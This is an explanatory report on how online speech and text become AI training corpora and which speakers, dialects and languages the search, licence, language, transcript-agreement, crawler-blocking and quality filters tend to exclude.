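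Use of private messaging varies widely by ethnicity and household income. In the 2026 survey, 56 per cent of Hispanic adults and 51 per cent of Asian adults used WhatsApp, compared with 40 per cent of Black adults and 24 per cent of White adults. WhatsApp is more common among adults in the richest households (40 per cent) than in the poorest (25 per cent). Hispanic adults, the group most likely to use WhatsApp, are also much more likely than White adults to use the public platforms TikTok and Instagram.

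Collectors who leave out private messages are more likely to miss a way of talking than a set of people. Someone who makes videos for strangers in careful English may send her mother voice notes that switch between English and Spanish every few words. A corpus of her videos includes her as a speaker but has no example of how she talks at home. Voice notes may also be the main way that people who find writing difficult communicate online. These recordings would be excellent training material, but taking them without permission would be a serious invasion of privacy, so collectors need to ask for them.

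Facebook is one of the few platforms that rural Americans are more likely to use than urban Americans, at 76 per cent against 67, and its age gap is much smaller than that of TikTok or Reddit. Corpus builders may still miss the regional speech of older rural people there, because users can limit their posts to friends and many groups admit only members. Most Reddit forums are open to any reader, but only 16 per cent of rural adults use Reddit.

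Pew Research Center's *Social Media* reports that nearly four in ten US adults belong to an online community, including Facebook groups, online video games and fan forums on Reddit. People may speak in a game and write in a forum, and settings chosen by the members or the platform determine whether outsiders can collect either kind of conversation.

### People who are online and stay quiet

Some people have a phone, a connection and an account but don't post because they fear the consequences. A woman who has left a violent husband has good reason to keep her voice and her street off the internet. Someone without legal papers may worry that an employer or the police will see their posts. Others post for a while, get abuse in the comments and stop. All of them may be online for hours a day, so surveys of access and platform use count them as users even though they don't post.

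People who are too afraid to post are hard to count, because a post they decide against leaves no trace on the platform and they are unlikely to give a researcher their usernames. Researchers can survey people about why they stopped. Gottfried (2026), in *About a Third of Americans Have Left an Online Community*, reported on a survey of 9,750 US adults in May and June 2026, in which the most common reason for leaving was loss of interest. Younger adults were more likely to have left, perhaps because they join more communities. Departures alone are therefore poor evidence of harassment, although harassment could still be a common reason for leaving in groups that get a lot of abuse, even if it is rare overall.

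Abuse damages a speech corpus most when it targets an ethnic group or mocks an accent, because it then drives away people who speak in similar ways.

Mockery can also change how people speak without stopping them from posting. If commenters keep laughing at a man's vowels, he may start to flatten them, read from a script, or replace his speech with music and captions. In the first two cases, a count of speakers by home region would still include him, even though his recorded accent might no longer be typical of that region.

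## How online audio becomes a speech corpus

A publicly posted recording enters a corpus only after a collector finds it, checks its licence, identifies its language, cuts it into clips and matches the clips to a transcript. Software makes most of these decisions, and it excludes more recordings from some kinds of speaker than from others.

Most large speech collections now start with YouTube. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, traced the origins of 3,916 public datasets from 1990 to 2024, 95 of them for speech recognition. Before about 2017, speech came mainly from telephone calls, audiobooks and people researchers had recruited. Internet video has overtaken all of these sources since 2018.

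It is less clear how much of the speech comes from YouTube, because the audit's figures conflict. Longpre and colleagues put it at nearly 1 million hours in one passage, but their summary table lists only 775,000 hours of speech from all sources. They give YouTube's share of speech as 69 per cent in another passage, which would be about 535,000 hours. That figure is safer because it fits the table. Most of those hours probably come from a single release, *YODAS* (Li, Takamichi and colleagues, 2024), which contains more than 500,000 hours of YouTube audio. The trend in hours is therefore weak evidence of what the makers of the other 94 datasets were doing.

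Organisations in Africa and South America account for under 0.2 per cent of the content in the audit, whether text, speech or video. This measures who makes datasets, which can be a poor guide to whose voices are in them. A speaker in Lagos can appear in a corpus assembled in Pittsburgh. Asian organisations made 39 per cent of the speech hours, mostly because of YODAS. Two universities in Tokyo built that corpus with one in the United States, and its largest language is English.

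The audit also covers only public datasets. *YODAS v3* (Chen, Takamichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies' internal collections can exceed 10 million hours, while its own corpus, the largest open one, has 1.1 million. The steps below come from open corpora, whose builders publish their methods. Companies may well use similar software, but outsiders can't check who drops out of their corpora.

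### Search terms and channel lists

YouTube publishes no list of its videos, so collectors search for them. Li and colleagues searched YouTube for keywords taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages, but kept getting the same popular videos. They found more by collecting everything else on the channels those videos came from, but this method favours people who upload a lot. A woman with 150 cooking videos can enter the corpus with all of them once one is found, while a neighbour who posted only a wedding clip is included only if that clip is found.

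For YODAS v3, the team built each language's keyword list from its own Wikipedia and asked YouTube for the newest videos instead of the most relevant. Both changes helped. But Wikipedia uses the written standard of a language, and the team dropped very rare words to keep the lists short. A video whose title is in dialect spelling, or is the file name the phone gave it, will match few of these keywords. Chen and colleagues measured the balance between languages, not between varieties of the same language, so the size of this loss is unknown.

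Random samples give some idea of what searches miss. Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier, so researchers can try identifiers at random until they hit real videos. In the post *How big is YouTube?*, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman calculates that if YouTube had a billion videos, a random address would work about once in 18.4 billion tries. Shortcuts made the method some 32,000 times as efficient, and McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) collected more than 10,000 videos over several months. In *Dialing for Videos*, they used this sample to estimate YouTube's size, languages and content, and to validate an older method that takes only hours. The older method exploits the way YouTube's search engine indexes identifiers containing a hyphen.

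Most YouTube videos get few views. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026), in *TubeStats and TokStats*, report that a video with 150 views has more than about 68 per cent of all videos on the platform, and that one with 1,000 views is in the top tenth. They warn that keyword searches oversample popular material. *SONIC-O1*, the benchmark of openly licensed YouTube videos, requires at least 500 views, or 100 for scarce topics such as emergency response. On most topics, that rule alone excludes more than two-thirds of YouTube videos.

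Many of these uploaders don't seem to want a large audience. Zheng and colleagues describe people who publicly post parts of their lives to share with a few friends or relatives. People probably use more dialect when talking to a few relatives than to thousands of strangers. If so, the videos that searches miss are the ones dialectologists would want most. This is an inference, because the published statistics cover views, length and language but not dialect.

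A list of channels has the same weakness as a search. *TubeCensus* (2026) identified 106 million channels, but their videos make up only about 30 to 36 per cent of YouTube. The census relies on captures in the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages, where channels with few subscribers appear less often.

Researchers cannot rely on platforms' own tools for random samples. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of TikTok's interface for researchers, in which more than 55 per cent of the supposedly random videos dated from Saturdays. YouTube now blocks automated queries more quickly, partly, they think, because companies scrape it for training data. The blocking makes it harder to find out what is missing from those companies' collections.

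Collectors can search for under-represented groups directly. SONIC-O1 added words such as "woman", "young adult" and "First Nations" to its topics, producing about 600 queries, but the dataset still leaned towards male-presenting speakers and people over 40. Such searches are difficult partly because a search engine can match these words only if something about the video mentions them, and few people put their age or ethnicity in a title.

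Bo Chen (2026), in *The Public Discourse Corpus (PDC)*, searched YouTube for interviews with public figures by name, then checked 122 of the results by hand. In 47 per cent of them, other people were talking about the public figure. A search for the name of a dialect may similarly return lectures about it in the standard language.

### Licences

Corpus builders who want to share their data usually keep only videos under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse them. YouTube applies its own standard licence unless the uploader chooses otherwise, so the filter selects people who know about the option and want it. A town council or university may have a licensing policy, while someone who films her garden has probably never looked at the licence setting.

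SONIC-O1 began with 2,237 candidate videos, of which 1,794 passed the licence check and only 231 then passed the checks on quality and content. These counts don't show whose videos were removed. Measuring whom the licence check excludes would still require comparing the age, region and education of speakers in Creative Commons videos with those of speakers in a random sample of all videos.

*One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) found that about 20 per cent of YouTube videos were in English at the end of 2022. YouTube-Commons and YODAS v3 both collect openly licensed YouTube videos, but English makes up 70 per cent of the first corpus and less than 2 per cent of the second. Comparing either corpus with YouTube as a whole is rough, because the YouTube figure is a share of videos and the corpus figures are shares of corpus size. Still, the gap between the two corpora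 suggests that their search methods mattered more than the licence did.

Longpre and colleagues point out that YouTube's terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site, even when the uploader has chosen a permissive licence.

Builders may also screen videos for content at this stage. For *Ara-BEST-RQ*, Elleuch, Whetten and colleagues (2026) started with more than 35,000 Creative Commons links from about 8,800 channels, inspected them for offensive material, and downloaded the remaining 26,000 videos. Arabic speakers mostly use Modern Standard Arabic for news and formal speech, and their own dialects for arguing and joking, so a screen for offensiveness may remove a larger share of dialect speech. The team gives no breakdown of the discarded videos that would test this.

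### Which language is it?

Speakers whose language is not on a corpus builder's list are excluded before any software runs. Emilia, a corpus of about 100,000 hours, covers six languages. For languages on the list, the builder has to know which language each video is in, and YouTube's information about this is often missing or wrong.

Li and colleagues used the captions as a guide. If a video had captions in several languages and they couldn't tell which matched the speech, they left the video without a transcript. This left about 144,000 hours unlabelled, a quarter of the corpus. A model can still learn general patterns of speech from this audio, but a recogniser can't learn from it which words go with which sounds. Some of these videos presumably have translated captions for foreign viewers, and in others people may switch between languages.

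The YODAS v3 team identified each video's language from the locale YouTube attaches to it, because running language detection on that much audio would have taken too much computing. By this measure, the corpus has roughly 25,000 hours of Welsh, more than its 17,000 hours of English, though Welsh has fewer than a million speakers. A large part of those Welsh hours is probably in another language, most likely English, so the corpus may include few Welsh speakers despite the high total. Elleuch and colleagues found YouTube's location tags consistently unreliable for identifying dialects, so they labeled the audio with their own dialect classifier.

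Software that identifies the language from the audio also makes mistakes. *Granary* (Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues, 2025) combined existing collections of European speech and used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to check the language of each clip, dropping those where Whisper's result differed from the label. Only about 20 per cent of the YODAS audio labelled Bulgarian and Ukrainian was kept. Many labels were surely wrong, but a correctly labelled clip is also dropped if Whisper mistakes a regional Ukrainian accent for Russian, and the retention rate can't distinguish the two cases.

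Koluguri and colleagues also filtered out clips containing more than one language. They were targeting recordings from the European Parliament, where an interpreter's voice often overlaps with the speaker's. The same rule would remove a clip of a woman switching between English and Spanish in one sentence, even if she posted it publicly under an open licence.

Random samples of YouTube also have this problem. McGrady and colleagues used Whisper to sort their videos by language and kept only those above a confidence threshold, which speakers of each language helped set. They list a conversation that switches between two languages, a phone recording in a loud bar and ambiguous dialects as hard cases. Their comparison of four languages therefore covers the clearer videos in each.

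### Cutting out the speech

A wedding video contains music, silence, clapping and a little talk. Corpus builders run a voice activity detector, which marks where somebody is speaking, and use those marks to cut the audio into clips. Elleuch and colleagues joined stretches of speech less than 250 milliseconds apart, split clips longer than 20 seconds and discarded those shorter than one second. That left 5,640 hours in 3.86 million clips. Half the clips are under three seconds, so the one-second rule probably removed many short replies.

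Together, these settings disadvantage anyone who speaks slowly. A man recovering from a stroke might say a word, wait half a second and say the next. The gaps are too long for the program to join the words, and most of the words are too short to be kept on their own, so an hour of his speech could add almost nothing to the corpus.

Koluguri and colleagues also filtered by rate of speech. They removed clips with unusually many or few characters for their length, on the assumption that these might contain noise, bad transcripts or "unusual speech patterns". They also removed transcripts with repeated sequences of words, a common Whisper error, and ones with phrases that Whisper tends to insert by mistake, such as "Thank you very much". These rules remove errors, but they may also remove speech from people who stutter or speak very slowly, and clips in which someone really did say "Thank you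 very much".

Background noise can exclude a speaker too. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) built a dataset from podcasts to test whether a transcript can reveal who was speaking. It kept a clip only if the speech was at least 15 decibels above the noise, or about 30 times as powerful, and there was almost no music behind it. A phone recording made in a shared kitchen may not meet that standard.

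Koluguri and colleagues published how much of each source remained after all their steps. MOSEL, the third source below, is made up of European Parliament recordings and audiobooks.

| Source | Hours before | Hours after | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| YODAS (YouTube) | 364,000 | 192,000 | 53% |
| YouTube-Commons | 255,000 | 122,000 | 48% |
| MOSEL | 441,000 | 329,000 | 75% |
| All three | 1,060,000 | 643,000 | 61% |

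YouTube supplied 58 per cent of the hours before filtering and 49 per cent after it. The filters shifted the collection towards politicians, interpreters and people reading books aloud. Much of the lost YouTube audio was presumably music or mislabelled speech that the filters were right to remove, so the shift overstates the loss of speakers. The table measures how each source's share changed, but there is no equivalent measurement for the speakers within each source.

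### When the transcript and the recogniser disagree

A speech recogniser needs transcripts to learn from, but McGrady and colleagues found very few captions uploaded by users in a random sample of YouTube videos. Such captions make up 3.7 per cent of YODAS v3, down from 20 per cent in the previous version. Nearly all its other transcripts are YouTube's automatic captions, which another recogniser produced.

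Automatic captions used to be poor training data. Li and colleagues trained one English model on 100,000 clips with user-uploaded captions and another on 100,000 clips with automatic ones. The first had a character error rate of 14.9 per cent and the second 32.3 per cent, mostly because the second model left out more words. Automatic captions have improved since, and the YODAS v3 team suspects that people now have less reason to write their own. YouTube's speech recogniser now produces the transcripts for most speakers in the corpus.

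Builders filter out bad transcripts by using a model to check them against the audio. Li and colleagues scored how well each caption fitted its audio and dropped clips with poor scores. Other builders measure the word error rate (WER) between the transcript and a speech recogniser's output, and discard the clip if it is too high. That treats disagreement as a sign of a bad transcript, though the recogniser may be wrong instead.

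Suppose a corpus builder has 1,000 hours of video with perfect captions, cut into 20-word clips. An existing speech recogniser gets 10 per cent of the words wrong in 900 of those hours and 35 per cent wrong in the other 100, which come from speakers of a dialect. The builder keeps a clip only if the caption and the recogniser's transcript differ by no more than 20 per cent, or four words in 20. If errors fall on words at random, the binomial distribution gives the chance that a clip passes.

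| Most disagreement allowed | Clips kept, other speakers | Clips kept, dialect speakers | Dialect's share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 30% | 99.8% | 42% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 96% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 68% | 1% | 0.2% |

At the 20 per cent threshold, the builder discards 88 hours of correctly transcribed dialect because the old recogniser failed to recognise the speech, even though the rule doesn't mention dialect.

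Real errors cluster in certain clips, which makes the effect less severe. If the recogniser gets 20 per cent of the words wrong in half of the dialect clips and 50 per cent wrong in the rest, the average is still 35 per cent, but about 32 per cent of the clips pass and the dialect makes up 3.6 per cent of the corpus. Nearly all the clips that pass come from the easier half, where the speakers sound most like those the recogniser already transcribes well. A model trained on them therefore gets few examples of the features that caused the errors.

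Tsaprazlis and colleagues ran two leading speech recognisers over each podcast clip and kept the clip only if the two transcripts differed by 10 per cent or less. But two recognisers can make the same mistake. If both insert an "is" that a speaker of African American Language did not say, the clip passes with the wrong transcript.

Strict filtering doesn't always produce a better model. When Li and colleagues tightened their threshold, the error rate fell at first, but the strictest setting was slightly worse than the one before it. They suspected that the remaining clips were shorter and had fewer words. Chen and colleagues trained recognisers on YODAS v3 in seven languages, removing none of the clips or the worst-scoring 10, 20 or 30 per cent. In six languages, the best model was trained without the score filter. For French, removing 30 per cent raised the word error rate from 17.2 to 21.8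 per cent. The exception was English, where the filter made little difference.

English had 4,500 hours of training audio in that experiment and the other languages had about 100 each, so losing any would hurt them more. The same may be true of a dialect with a few dozen hours in a large corpus, although the experiment didn't test dialects. Its test recordings came from Common Voice, where volunteers read sentences aloud.

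A researcher could easily measure a filter's effect on different groups of speakers by running it over a dataset whose speakers reported their own demographic details, such as the 593 people in Fair-speech, and comparing how many of each group's clips pass. Those recordings already have careful transcripts, so any difference between groups would come from the filter and the speech recogniser behind it.

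### Limits per speaker

Some builders limit how much they take from one person. Bo Chen sampled evenly across the public figures up to a cap, and ended up with 998 videos of 100 speakers. A cap stops a few prolific people from dominating a corpus, but it discards a lot of data when posting is as uneven as it is on TikTok. In the earlier example of 1,000 users and 10,000 public videos, the 250 most active users had 9,800. A limit of five videos per user would reduce their share from 98 to 86 per cent but shrink the collection to 1,450 videos, a loss few builders will accept. The 600 users with no public videos would still be absent.

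The builder also has to know who is speaking. The channel is only a rough substitute for the speaker's identity, since one channel can feature a whole family and one person can appear on many channels. Programs can separate the voices in a recording, but they need the audio. When Chen asked a language model to pick out the interviewer from the transcripts of 35 interviews with the investor Ray Dalio, it assigned nearly everything to Dalio. A method that used the audio was right for 92 per cent of 60 hand-checked utterances.

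### Podcasts

Podcasts are easier to collect than videos because their makers publish feeds, which are lists of episodes that any podcast app can read. SPoRC, a corpus that Tsaprazlis and colleagues drew on, has more than 1.1 million English episodes from May and June 2020. Software has separated the voices in 220,000 hours of this audio and identified 386,000 hosts and 535,000 guests.

Podcasts can bring people into a speech corpus who would never post on a video platform themselves, provided that a host thinks of inviting them. A guest needs no microphone, account or upload allowance, so a retired miner who has never posted anything can be included because a local history podcast interviewed him.

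SPoRC has no details about individual speakers, so Tsaprazlis and colleagues used only episodes with a single voice, which again excluded guests. Of those episodes, they kept only the middle half by word count. After the filters for noise, music and agreement, 10,165 SPoRC speakers remained. Software estimated that 59 per cent were male, 11 per cent were 60 or over and 77 per cent had a North American accent. None of the 15 other English accents it could recognise accounted for more than 6 per cent.

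The same figures are not reported for the discarded speakers, so the skew could come entirely from who makes podcasts or partly from the filters. The software's labels also contain errors. Three people judged 50 recordings for each trait, and their majority verdict matched the software's label in 98 per cent of recordings for sex, 88 per cent for accent and 64 per cent for age. The count of older speakers is therefore the least reliable of the three.

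## How posts and web pages become a text corpus

The effort and expense of posting should keep fewer people out of text corpora than out of speech corpora, but much of the text that language models learn from is published by organisations rather than individuals. A plumbing firm's website, for example, may contain nothing written by the plumber. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) sorted 10.3 million websites with English pages by who ran them and found that about three-quarters belonged to organisations.

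### Where the text comes from

The main source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages dating back to 2008. Its crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches, covers only part of the web. Filtered versions of the archive supplied more than 80 per cent of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025).

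Compared with the million most visited websites, a billion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads) from a 2025 crawl had less adult material and more German, but otherwise a similar mix of languages and subjects. The crawl is therefore a reasonable sample of popular websites, which is very different from a sample of people. Half of the million most visited websites are mainly in English, and nearly a fifth are shops.

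Corpus builders often add Wikipedia and forum posts. A company that owns a platform can also train language models on posts that outsiders can't gather in bulk, as Meta can with Facebook and Instagram. Rural Americans use Facebook far more than Reddit, so Meta may hold far more of their writing than anyone who relies on a public crawl.

### Websites that block crawlers

A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers don't have to comply, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies in which those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the file. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its training crawler, GPTBot, would follow robots.txt, and blocking has grown since. By September 2025, 10.6 per cent of the million most visited websites blocked GPTBot, and 9.5 per cent blocked Common Crawl's crawler.

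Professional publishers block crawlers the most. OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, was blocked by 25.2 per cent of the thousand most visited websites and 34.2 per cent of news outlets, but only 4 per cent of shops. Among outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual reporting, 55.4 per cent blocked it, compared with 3.7 per cent of those rated low. A corpus whose builder respects the blocks therefore contains less writing by journalists and relatively more by shopkeepers and campaigners.

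In FineWeb, a large English corpus made from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent between 2020 and 2025, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't show that blocking caused the fall. The loss for dialect speakers is probably small, because news outlets write mostly in the standard variety.

A block also covers everyone who writes on a site, whatever they would have chosen themselves. Medium, which hosts essays by its members, announced in 2023 that it would block AI crawlers, and the decision applied to every member. The decision is harder for a small site, because blocking a crawler to avoid training may also remove the site from search results if the crawler serves both purposes. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a more detailed successor to robots.txt, reports that more than a third of classified crawler requests come from crawlers that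 serve several purposes.

How much text the blocks remove depends on which restrictions a corpus builder respects. *terms.txt* summarises an audit, led by Shayne Longpre, of several large web corpora between April 2023 and April 2024. Over that period, the share of tokens covered by robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost none to more than 5 per cent, and to more than a quarter for tokens from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service, which crawlers don't read, restricted 45 per cent of C4, another corpus made from Common Crawl.

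FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that by August 2025, sites were blocking Common Crawl from pages that had supplied more than 20 per cent of FineWeb-Edu's tokens from crawls before 2024. A builder who applies blocks only from the day they appear keeps this older text, so the corpus represents the writers on those sites as they wrote years ago.

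The training data for *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, excludes all pages from sites that blocked any of a list of AI crawlers, even pages from crawls made before the block. This removed more tokens in English than in other languages, so the other languages' share of the data rose slightly.

### Licences and logins

Some publishers block every AI company except one that pays them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti name the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* among the newspapers that allowed OpenAI's crawlers and blocked others. As these deals spread, each company's corpus contains a different set of writers, and outsiders can't see which writers are in each corpus.

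Reddit has gone from an open source of text to a largely closed one in less than four years. In April 2023 it said it would charge large companies for its data (Fortune, 2023). In 2024 it licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI. Later it allowed the Internet Archive to copy only its homepage, because AI companies had been taking posts from the archive's copies, according to The Decoder's *Reddit says AI companies misused the Wayback Machine to scrape its content*.

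In July 2026, *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (International Business Times, 2026) described reports that Reddit's AI licensing deal with Google would lapse. In October, Reddit announced that visitors would have to log in to read most of the site. Reddit is testing this first outside the United States (Bell, *Reddit will force users to log in*, 2026). One aim is to keep AI companies from scraping posts, according to *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026).

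Reddit's American users are disproportionately young, well-off graduates, so its closure removes people who were already overrepresented in text corpora. But it also removes informal writing about ordinary life, which is scarce in a crawl full of shops and company pages. Collections made before the closure will keep circulating.

ykevinzhang (2026), in *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos*, describes two arrangements that could replace free access, a fee for each page crawled and a flat licence. Either would favour developers with money. University researchers and others who publish their corpora would probably lose the most text, and theirs are the corpora that anyone can check for missing people.

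### How a filter decides what is good text

Most of a raw crawl is poor training material, such as menus, duplicated pages and lists of product codes, so builders filter it heavily. They usually begin with a language identifier, a program that guesses which language a page is in and gives a confidence score. A block list then removes every page that contains a forbidden word, and a toxicity classifier removes pages that resemble insults or threats. Simple rules can catch other unsuitable pages. DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model remove pages that are too short, repeat themselves, contain too many symbols or lack common English words.

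Quality classifiers are harder to interpret because the builder has to define quality, which she does by choosing a reference text. Suppose she takes 300 million tokens of Wikipedia as the good examples and 300 million tokens of random web pages as the ordinary ones. She trains a classifier to tell the two apart by giving each word a weight for how strongly it indicates Wikipedia. The classifier then scores every page in the crawl, and she keeps the pages above a threshold. A page scores well if its vocabulary resembles that of an encyclopedia, whether or not it is accurate or well written.

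Some corpus builders train a small language model on Wikipedia and score each web page by how well the model predicts its words. The filter for GPT-3's web data instead favored pages that resembled books, Wikipedia and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Reddit users have therefore influenced corpora that contain none of their posts.

### African American Language in 12 corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, measured how much AAL remains after this process. They searched 12 openly available, mostly English corpora, using samples of the four largest. To find AAL, they used a classifier that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016 by relating the words in tweets to the ethnic makeup of the places where people posted them. Deas and colleagues counted a document as AAL if the classifier rated AAL as its most likely category.

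African American Language (AAL) was scarce in every corpus examined. Its share of documents ranged from 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu, which accepts only educational pages, to 0.18 per cent in RedPajama-v2, which was barely filtered. Excluding FineWeb-Edu, the lowest share was 0.007 per cent.

Deas and colleagues compare these shares with the US population, a demanding standard for corpora that contain English from all over the world. The shares also count only documents written in AAL, and many AAL speakers write in mainstream English. If a Black lawyer writes her firm's website in mainstream English, the shares leave out that text even when it is in the corpus.

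Deas and colleagues could observe one filter's effect directly by examining C4 with and without its block list, which consists mostly of obscene and sexual words.

| | Without the block list | With the block list | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Documents classified as AAL | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

On these counts, the block list was nearly five times as likely to remove a document classified as AAL as a document of any kind, and AAL's share of the corpus fell from 0.11 to 0.07 per cent. A second program looked for 17 grammatical features, and all of them were rarer in the text that remained. Dropping *is*, as in "he working late", was the most common feature before filtering and much less prominent afterwards.

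The study's main weakness is its classifier. Three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts and found recognisable AAL features in fewer than half of them. The share was lowest among the texts the classifier was most certain about.

| Classifier's probability of AAL | Texts in C4 | Share with AAL features, according to the readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
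| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and over | 120 | 23.0% |

Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and names of musicians such as Lil Wayne. A page of rappers' names probably scores highly because it has almost no neutral words to lower its score. Weighting each rate by the number of texts in its row gives 42 per cent overall. If that held for every text classified as AAL in C4, the true share would be nearer 0.03 than 0.07 per cent. The classifier must also miss some AAL, particularly in long documents where only a few sentences have a distinctive feature, and counting those texts would raise the share.

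Even texts with AAL features often came from sources other than AAL speakers' everyday writing. About 12 per cent of the AAL documents in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, and nearly 15 per cent did before the block list was applied. Deas and colleagues consider these minimum figures because their collection of lyrics was incomplete, although a run that short could occasionally match by chance. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but few people write that way in everyday life.

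The readers judged 51 per cent of the C4 texts with AAL features unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-generated. Others came from forum users imitating AAL, or from companies, one of which invited its followers to "Ball out by clicking the link below." Some were in another variety, such as a passage in Hawaiian Creole. Readers can be too suspicious. Those in an earlier study judged 21 per cent of human-written AAL texts unnatural or not human. Still, the findings suggest that only about a fifth of the texts the classifier picked out were by native AAL speakers.

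The readers also rated about a quarter of the remaining texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but they agreed on that question no more often than they would have by chance, so the figure is unreliable.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters, covering language, toxicity and quality, on 235,490 AAL documents from RedPajama-v2 and the same number in the English associated with White Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the AAL documents. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference text, even though Wikipedia contains hardly any AAL.

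These 13 results are less certain than they look. The AAL documents were those the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8, but in C4 the readers found AAL features in less than a third of such texts. Some of the filters may have been correctly rejecting lists of search terms. The AAL documents were also about a third shorter on average, and longer pages tend to score higher on most of the filters Lucy and colleagues examined.

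A second test avoids the classifier's errors in part by using AAL from known sources. It compared transcripts of conversations in the Corpus of Regional African American Language with tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics. But transcripts of ordinary conversation are rare online, so filters seldom encounter them. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

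### Whose websites the filters remove

Most web pages carry no information about who wrote them, so it is hard to measure how a filter affects different groups of people. Lucy and colleagues addressed this by using what people write about themselves. They took websites with an "about me" or similarly named page from 24 Common Crawl snapshots, extracted the person's occupation and country, and paired that page with a random page from the same site. They then ran six quality filters and four language filters on the random pages.

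The occupations with the highest and lowest rates changed with the reference text. The table compares keeping only the top-scoring tenth of pages with removing only the lowest-scoring tenth. A filter unrelated to occupation would keep about 10 per cent of each occupation's pages in the first setting and remove about 10 per cent in the second.

| Reference text | Most often in the top tenth | Most often in the bottom tenth |
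|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20%, "mommas" 20% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |

A page's subject had the strongest influence on its quality score, and occupation mattered largely because it affects what people write about. A home inspector, for example, writes about roofs and damp, which get little attention in encyclopedias or from Reddit users. All five classifiers that used a reference text also gave lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, though the relationship was weak.

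A study described by Lucy and colleagues gives better evidence on social class. Suchin Gururangan and others ran GPT-3's quality filter on high school newspapers and found that text from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas was more likely to pass. Because all the text was school journalism, differences in subject are a less likely explanation here than for home inspectors and sopranos.

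Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. Gopher's rules, for example, removed 25.9 per cent of pages by individuals and 28.3 per cent of those by organisations, whose pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive. Also unexpectedly, a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its pages' scores.

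Location mattered for the language filters. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Subject matter explains some of the gap, because many East Asian sites list manufactured goods, but pages from Asia still had the lowest language scores after Lucy and colleagues controlled for subject and page length.

Language-identification programs gave some pages containing English low scores for two reasons. The programs sometimes mistook English for another language when it contained unfamiliar names and places. Other pages mixed languages, for example by printing the same paragraph in English and Chinese. A program that expects one language per page lowers the score of the whole page, so a bilingual writer's English paragraphs can be left out of the corpus along with the others.

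The study covered people who had built a website and described themselves on it, and creative and media jobs were the most common. It left out people who write only comments or forum posts. It also left out pages that an initial language check had rejected as not English enough, so it probably understates how much text by bilingual writers the filters remove. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter alone, whereas corpus builders apply several in succession.

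### Languages with many speakers and few pages

Filtering cannot recover text that nobody has put online. Bengali has about 285 million speakers, or roughly 3.5 per cent of the world's people, but Roy and Roy put its share of web content below 0.5 per cent, against 49.5 per cent for English. Bengali's share of web content is therefore at most a seventh of its share of the world's people.

Internet access explains only part of the shortage. At the end of 2024, 47.2 per cent of people in Bangladesh were online, compared with 76 per cent of people worldwide in 2026. The difference in dates overstates the gap, but even so, lower access alone would leave Bengali with about 60 per cent of a proportional share.

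Held, Harris and colleagues (2023) describe other obstacles in *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP*. Writing online in a language requires keyboards and character codes for its script, and writers also want readers. They cite research by András Kornai which found that the size of a language's online community predicts its future online better than its number of speakers does. A Bengali engineer who wants advice on a bridge will probably ask in English because more engineers will see the question, which leaves one fewer page in Bengali for the next engineer to find.

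Roy and Roy compare about 30 billion Bengali tokens in Sangraha, a collection for Indian languages, with about 2 trillion English tokens in another corpus, a ratio of 1 to 67. The two collections aren't directly comparable, and Roy and Roy offer the ratio only as an order of magnitude. Token counts can also overstate the Bengali share, because common software breaks Bengali into smaller pieces than English. In their illustration, the programming message "list index out of range" takes 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bengali.

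Population is a poor guide to online presence for other languages too. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) compared the offline strength of 7,613 languages with their presence in web crawls, Wikipedia and other collections. They judged offline strength by the number of first-language speakers and whether parents still pass the language on. Javanese, with more than 69 million speakers, has very little presence online, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, has a great deal.

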